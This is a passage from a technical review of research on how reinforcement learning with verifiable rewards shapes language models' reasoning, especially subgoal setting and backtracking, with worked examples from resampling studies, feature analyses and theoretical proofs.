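2. Keep only the continuations in which the model replaces the sentence with one that has a different meaning.
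3. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and sample another 100 continuations.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Step 2 is necessary because a model will often write almost the same sentence again, which reveals nothing about what would have happened without it. For step 4, let p(a) be the share of continuations that reach answer a with the original sentence, and q(a) the share with a different one. The sentence's influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

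Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) )

Suppose that 80% of continuations answer 19 and 20% answer 20 with the original sentence, while the shares are 30% and 70% with a different sentence. The influence of the original sentence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the two sets of shares were swapped, so that the original sentence moved answers from 19 to 20, its influence would be about 0.53. The measure captures how much a sentence changes the answer but doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

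Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one wrong trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that state a plan, express uncertainty or backtrack had consistently more influence on the answer than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Sentences that check earlier work had less influence. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model gave similar results for planning and backtracking.

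An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gives a different ranking, with calculations as the most important sentences. The two results are compatible. In Countdown, "first I need to make 8" doesn't give the model a complete expression, so forcing an answer there would make the sentence look unimportant. The calculation that follows supplies the expression, but the model might not have done that calculation without the subgoal.

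In one trace, for example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The expected accuracy of the continuations fell over several sentences as the model pursued its first approach, then rose sharply at the sentence where it switched to converting the number to decimal. The model worked out the decimal value, 419,430, and used it to get 19.

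That sentence worked as a good subgoal should, because it led to an intermediate result that the model calculated and then used. It also changed the model's approach. A judge's choice to label it planning or backtracking is partly subjective, which is a reason not to treat the two categories as mutually exclusive.

A plan can also influence a solution that turns out to be wrong. In another trace, the model had to count the digits in a book's page numbers and got the wrong answer. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place still made the next step, "Starting with the 4's", 39 percentage points more likely.

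Backtracking can affect the answer a great deal while the answer is still open and very little afterwards. This would explain why it had a high influence here but made no difference in the experiments that removed it. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point at which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which excludes most of the repeated checking that Cheng and colleagues found. Bogdan and colleagues also chose problems on which the model was unsure, where any sentence can more easily change the answer.

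The main results come from only 20 traces, and both models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, not directly through reinforcement learning. The planning category is also broader than subgoal setting. One of its examples, "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", names a method but no intermediate result.

### What changed inside a model during training

If training taught a model to plan, its planning features might grow stronger. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through GRPO training. The study calls this the base model, although it is already instruction-tuned. The researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 checkpoints together, so that each feature would mean the same thing throughout.

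Over 600 training steps, most of the change occurred in about ten features. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while those that weakened responded to things such as the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The training reward required both a correct answer and the right format. The researchers therefore measured the two separately, and tested what happened when they added the strengthened features to the starting model:

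| Model | Correct answer in any format | Answer in the required format | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Starting model with the features added | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| After 600 steps of training | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Short training mostly taught the model to present answers it could already work out. Adding the features could therefore reproduce most of the measured gain without making the model much better at mathematics. The differences in the first column are well within the margin of error.

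Another 2,000 steps of training raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. However, activating the arithmetic features in the starting model raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

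The researchers attribute this result to timing. The trained model keeps these features active as it writes, whereas in the starting model they gradually fade. Holding them at a fixed level does not recreate the way they rise and fall as the calculation requires. The features may also depend on other changes made by training, in which case activating them alone would achieve little. Under either explanation, a feature can be necessary for an ability without being enough to produce it.

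The study did not look for subgoals. The feature closest to a subgoal marks the start of a new step, and strengthening it might well produce more sentences beginning with "First" or "Next" without changing how the model solves the problem.

### Choosing a subgoal and writing it down

Researchers have repeatedly reduced backtracking and found that accuracy hardly changed. There is no similar result for planning sentences, and *Thought Anchors* suggests that changing one can change the answer. It is therefore reasonable to think that at least some stated subgoals help determine what a model does next.

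Resampling a reasoning step mostly compares one plan with another. If a model fails after writing "first I need to make 7" instead of "first I need to make 8", the choice of subgoal mattered. But the model might have done just as well by making 8 without stating that subgoal. Whether stating subgoals is useful is a separate question, and the interpretation of subgoal counts in traces depends on the answer.

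Researchers could test whether stated subgoals affect the answer by using traces in which the model states a subgoal and then pursues it. They would delete the statement, keep the first calculation that follows from it, and let the model continue. If accuracy stayed the same, the statement would have only described a choice the model could carry out anyway. If accuracy fell, particularly on problems where the subgoal takes many steps to reach, the statement would be helping the model keep working toward the subgoal. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether reinforcement learning makes models rely more on the subgoals they state or only state them more often.

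## What mathematical analyses prove

As the rule for GRPO showed, the reward can't act directly on text the model never writes. How much this limit matters depends on how much the model writes during training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each. If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in a rollout, its chance of appearing at least once in a given step is 1 − (1 − p)^512. The table assumes that p stays the same throughout the run.

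| Probability per rollout | Chance of appearing in a given step | Expected appearances in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | about 5,300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | about 5 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | about 0.005 |

A researcher who read 100 responses from the base model would probably miss a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000, yet it would appear in training every two or three steps. A claim that a behaviour is absent from the base model is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses sampled. The outcome is harder to predict for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in a million. If it produces the only correct rollout in a group of 16, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, so even a few appearances could have some effect. But if the rollouts containing the behaviour are wrong, or the whole group is correct, training does not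 reinforce it.

The run went through its problems about 1.6 times, so each problem got about 26 rollouts. A trick that solves only one problem therefore had about 26 chances to appear, while a habit that helps on many problems, such as stating a subgoal, had 5.3 million. Training is much more likely to find a rare general habit than a rare solution to one problem, and pass@k on individual problems mainly measures whether the model can find such solutions.

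### Support and what reweighting can do

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a nonzero probability. Training that only reweights a model's responses can't add to its support. As Li and Liu pointed out, hardly any text has zero probability under a language model. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether a model solves a question at least once in a fixed number of attempts. A model that fails all of 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

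Wu and colleagues also derive the effect of an idealised update that raises the reward while staying as close as possible to the base model. This update multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so correct responses become more common but their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

This implies a limit on how often the trained model states subgoals. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and states a subgoal in 60% of its correct responses and 20% of its wrong ones, or 24% of all responses. If the idealised update made every response correct, the overall share would rise to 60%. Any further rise would have to come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as the effect of training on other problems. Researchers could check this by comparing a trained model's correct responses with the base model's correct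 responses to the same problems.

Real training departs from the idealised update, under which pass@k could never fall. Wu and colleagues found that, with thousands of attempts at each question, one ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters had gained successes on 48 questions and lost them on 175.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what pretraining has to achieve for later sampling to succeed. Let π be a reference distribution of responses, such as the training data, and π̂ the pretrained model. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from π, the coverage profile is

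Cov_N = P( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N )

Cov_N is the share of reference responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the reference is, so a lower value is better. Suppose the reference contains three solutions to a puzzle, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model writes them with probabilities of 6%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The ratios are 10, 300 and 10,000. Cov_100 is 40%, because the second and third solutions have ratios above 100, and Cov_1,000 is 10%, because only the third has a ratio above 1,000.

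Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their main theorem is that ordinary next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it reduces the usual measure of prediction error, which can grow with response length. In one graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while prediction kept improving, so the model that predicts best is not always the best starting point for later training.

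The theorem assumes that the model class can represent the training data exactly and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. Applying it to a particular task also requires assuming that the data contain good responses. The theorem treats each response as a whole, so it does not model any intermediate steps.

The proof of necessity also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, for which Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions are unclear. Best-of-N draws every sample from the same fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model after each round, so a solution that is out of reach at the start may become reachable later.

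### Learning to follow a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that this can happen on a simple task. The model gets the arrows of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. For example, the chains might be

A → B → C → D → E → F

U → V → W → X → Y → Z

The model writes letters one at a time until it writes F or Z. It receives a reward of 1 if that letter is the end of the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise.

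If the chains are long enough, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always give the answer immediately, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. It has to write intermediate letters, but it can earn the reward without always following the arrows, because a model that moves back and forth along the right chain, even if mostly backwards, will also eventually reach the right end.

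Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax step. They prove that rewarding only the final answer makes the model follow the arrows with a probability as close to 1 as desired, whatever the starting point. The training time needed grows polynomially with the length of the chain. But this requires a fixed share of the training examples to start close to the end of the chain. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

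A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose the model follows the arrow with probability p at each letter, and otherwise jumps to a random place from which both ends are equally likely. If the end is d arrows away, the chance of success is 1/2 + p^d/2. The table shows how much this chance would increase if p rose from 50% to 60%.

| Start | Arrows to the end | Success if p is 50% | Success if p is 60% | Gain in percentage points |
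|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| C | 3 | 56.3% | 60.8% | 4.6 |
| A | 5 | 51.6% | 53.9% | 2.3 |
| In a longer chain | 20 | 50.00005% | 50.002% | 0.002 |

On the 20-arrow problem, following one more arrow makes almost no difference, because the model will almost certainly jump later, but it makes a large difference when the model starts from E. The model uses the same weights at every letter, so what it learns at E also helps it at A. Once short examples have raised p to 95%, the model solves the 20-arrow problem 67.9% of the time, and raising p to 96% increases this to 72.1%, so the model can now learn from the long problem too.

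With p at 50%, the model would follow all 20 arrows in about one rollout in a million. The complete procedure therefore almost never appears at the start of training, although each step is common. The procedure is composed in the sense used here, but it is a simple case because every step is the same move.

The theorem depends on several other assumptions:

- The model already prefers forward moves to backward ones.
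- It treats all letters alike and never repeats the previous one.
- Training changes only the attention weights and uses exact average gradients.
- The training examples start either near the end or far from it, with none in between.

Ran-Milo and colleagues got similar results in experiments that relaxed most of these conditions, but a large pretrained model has many layers and is trained on many tasks with noisy gradients. An "intermediate step" here is also only the next move, because the model writes B after A without ever naming D as a goal.

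### Predictions about problem difficulty

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the role of easy examples by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the final answer and its format. After training only on problems at difficulty level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the model had never trained on level 15. Easy examples still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed.

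A language model annotated 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task in which the relevant equations formed a single chain. In 98 of them, the trained model first worked back from the requested variable to find what it depended on, then calculated forwards. This backward chaining is much closer to setting subgoals than anything in the theorem. Determining whether the model learned it during training would require the same count for the original model's correct solutions.

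Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, add that the gaps between difficulty levels matter too. In their theory, a small transformer can already carry out each operation perfectly and has to learn which one comes next. Rewarding only the final answer works for short sequences, but beyond a critical length the training signal is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this. Progress is fairly steady if each length is at most a small multiple of the one before, but if the lengths are far apart, training stalls for a long time before each sudden improvement.

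For example, if every step is equally reliable, a model that solves 90% of five-step problems would solve 81% of ten-step problems but only 0.003% of 500-step problems. It would have to become almost perfect at five steps before the longest problems provided a useful signal. Huang and colleagues saw the predicted difference when they trained models to multiply numbers. When the numbers of digits in the problems were closely spaced, the models progressed steadily from easy to hard problems. When they were widely spaced, accuracy on the harder problems stayed flat for long periods and in some cases never rose. Here too, a step is the next operation rather than a stated target.

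In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with models trained from scratch, training helped most at the edge of what the model could already do. This result seems to support using harder problems, but the two findings are compatible because a graded mixture keeps providing problems at that edge as the model improves.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the predicted failure, with existing methods failing on a graph with ten branches of length ten, where the model starts with no successes. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training only on very simple problems didn't prepare a model for hard ones either. In Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments, models trained only on three-number puzzles learned to collect the format reward and got no further, while models trained only on four-number puzzles avoided this. The theorems can't explain that result because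 they don't include a format reward.

### Finding the way out of a dead end

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study a task in which most routes are dead ends, unlike the chain task, where the model never has to choose between promising routes. Their graph forks into W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", each a pair of points joined by L parallel edges.

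The model chooses each move based only on its last one. That move gives its current direction, but not its earlier path or which target it has to reach. Its best strategy is to go to the end of a branch, come straight back if the target isn't there, and try again. Before post-training, it chooses at random among all the edges at each point, including the one it has just used.

Wei and Kim first consider supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths to the target. These paths contain no backward moves, so the model learns to go forward reliably, but its choices when facing backwards stay random. Suppose L is 5 and the model is backing out of a dead end. Each time it gets back across a diamond, one edge leads towards the fork and five lead forward again. If it takes one of the five, it keeps going forward, as it was trained to, until it reaches the dead end again.

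The table shows the average number of moves from the dead end back to the fork. The imitation figures come from Wei and Kim's recurrence, and the others follow from the same rules.

| Diamonds in the branch | Before post-training | After imitating shortest paths | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 213 | 5 |
| 3 | 87 | 1,580 | 7 |
| 4 | 145 | about 11,400 | 9 |

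Imitating perfect solutions makes the model worse at leaving a dead end than it was before. Wei and Kim prove that the whole search takes time proportional to W × K after reinforcement learning and W × L^K after imitation, so the gap grows exponentially with K, the number of diamonds.

Reinforcement learning can do better because the model's own rollouts include dead ends. If the model turns round again halfway out of one, the search takes longer, so training favours continuing towards the fork. At first, training can favour the wrong direction in the middle of a branch, because a model heading back towards the fork may be leaving a dead end or may have turned round by accident on its way to the target. As forward moves become reliable, these accidental turns disappear and the model learns to keep going back.

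The proof depends on a length penalty, although Wei and Kim attribute the result to outcome reward alone in the paper's abstract. Every rollout continues until it finds the target and so earns the same reward for success. Only the penalty gives a shorter search more reward than a longer one. They expect a fixed length limit to have the same effect but don't prove it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a length limit and no length penalty, which is closer to the unproved case. A length limit also determined which procedures spread in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting task.

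The exponential gap also depends on the model's lack of memory. If a separate program stops the model from using any edge twice in the same direction, the search after imitation takes time proportional to only W × K × L. A language model can read what it has already written, so after imitating perfect solutions it would probably do better than the theorem implies.

With three diamonds and L equal to 5, the untrained model in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* would go straight back to the fork about once in 370 tries, which is fairly common by the standard of the sampling table. Training makes this behaviour reliable. The conference's lay summary of the paper, however, describes the ability to backtrack as "not natively present in the base model".

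Wei and Kim also show that imitation works well if the examples come from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The important difference is therefore whether the training data include recovery from dead ends. Cai and colleagues' Countdown results fit this: priming with one failed attempt led to much better results than priming with direct solutions. In Wei and Kim's analysis, a step is again a single move, and backtracking means reversing direction. The model doesn't judge that an approach is failing or set a new target.

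### When the reward favours the wrong step

A useful step doesn't always raise the chance of success straight away. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices among fixed operations, each of which produces the next token. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success if the model chooses it) / P(success if the model chooses something else)

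They prove that training on successful responses makes the operation more likely on average if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. This result resembles Abdulsalam and colleagues' rule for GRPO, but applies to a choice at a particular step. If the right operation has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

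In some problems, a partly correct solution earns no credit. Suppose the model has to multiply an unknown selection from a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. If it selects even one number wrongly, its answer is right only half the time, the same as guessing. For a model that starts with random selections, each correct choice gives an advantage of only 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 524,000 when d is 20.

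In another example, the reward leads a weak model to the wrong method. The model makes two choices. It always succeeds if both are right, succeeds half the time if both are wrong, and fails if only one is right. Let p be its initial chance of making each choice correctly. After a right first choice, it succeeds with probability p, and after a wrong one, with probability (1 − p)/2. The right first choice is therefore better only if p is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training reaches perfect accuracy if p starts above 1/3 and gets stuck at 50% if it starts below.

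The same reasoning can be applied to subgoals, though Barzilai and colleagues don't do so. Suppose a model solves 20% of Countdown puzzles without stating a subgoal. When it states one, the subgoal is good half the time, and the model solves the puzzle with probability q after a good subgoal and never after a bad one. Its success rate is then q/2, so stating a subgoal helps only if q is above 40%. If weak arithmetic kept q below that, training would teach the model to stop stating subgoals, even if they would have helped it later. This would fit Wang, Xu and colleagues' claim that models first become reliable at routine steps and only then improve their planning.

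The proofs assume that the operations never change and that learning at one step doesn't affect other steps. In a language model, one set of weights produces both the subgoal and the calculation that follows, so q could rise while the model is still learning whether to state subgoals.

Nadgir and colleagues' analysis of the best number of steps shows why dividing a problem can reduce errors, but not how a model would learn to divide it through training. To study that, one could change the traversal task so that several arrows leave each point, let the model name a halfway point before it moves, and make its later moves depend on that choice. The goal would be to prove that rewarding only the final answer leads the model to name useful halfway points.
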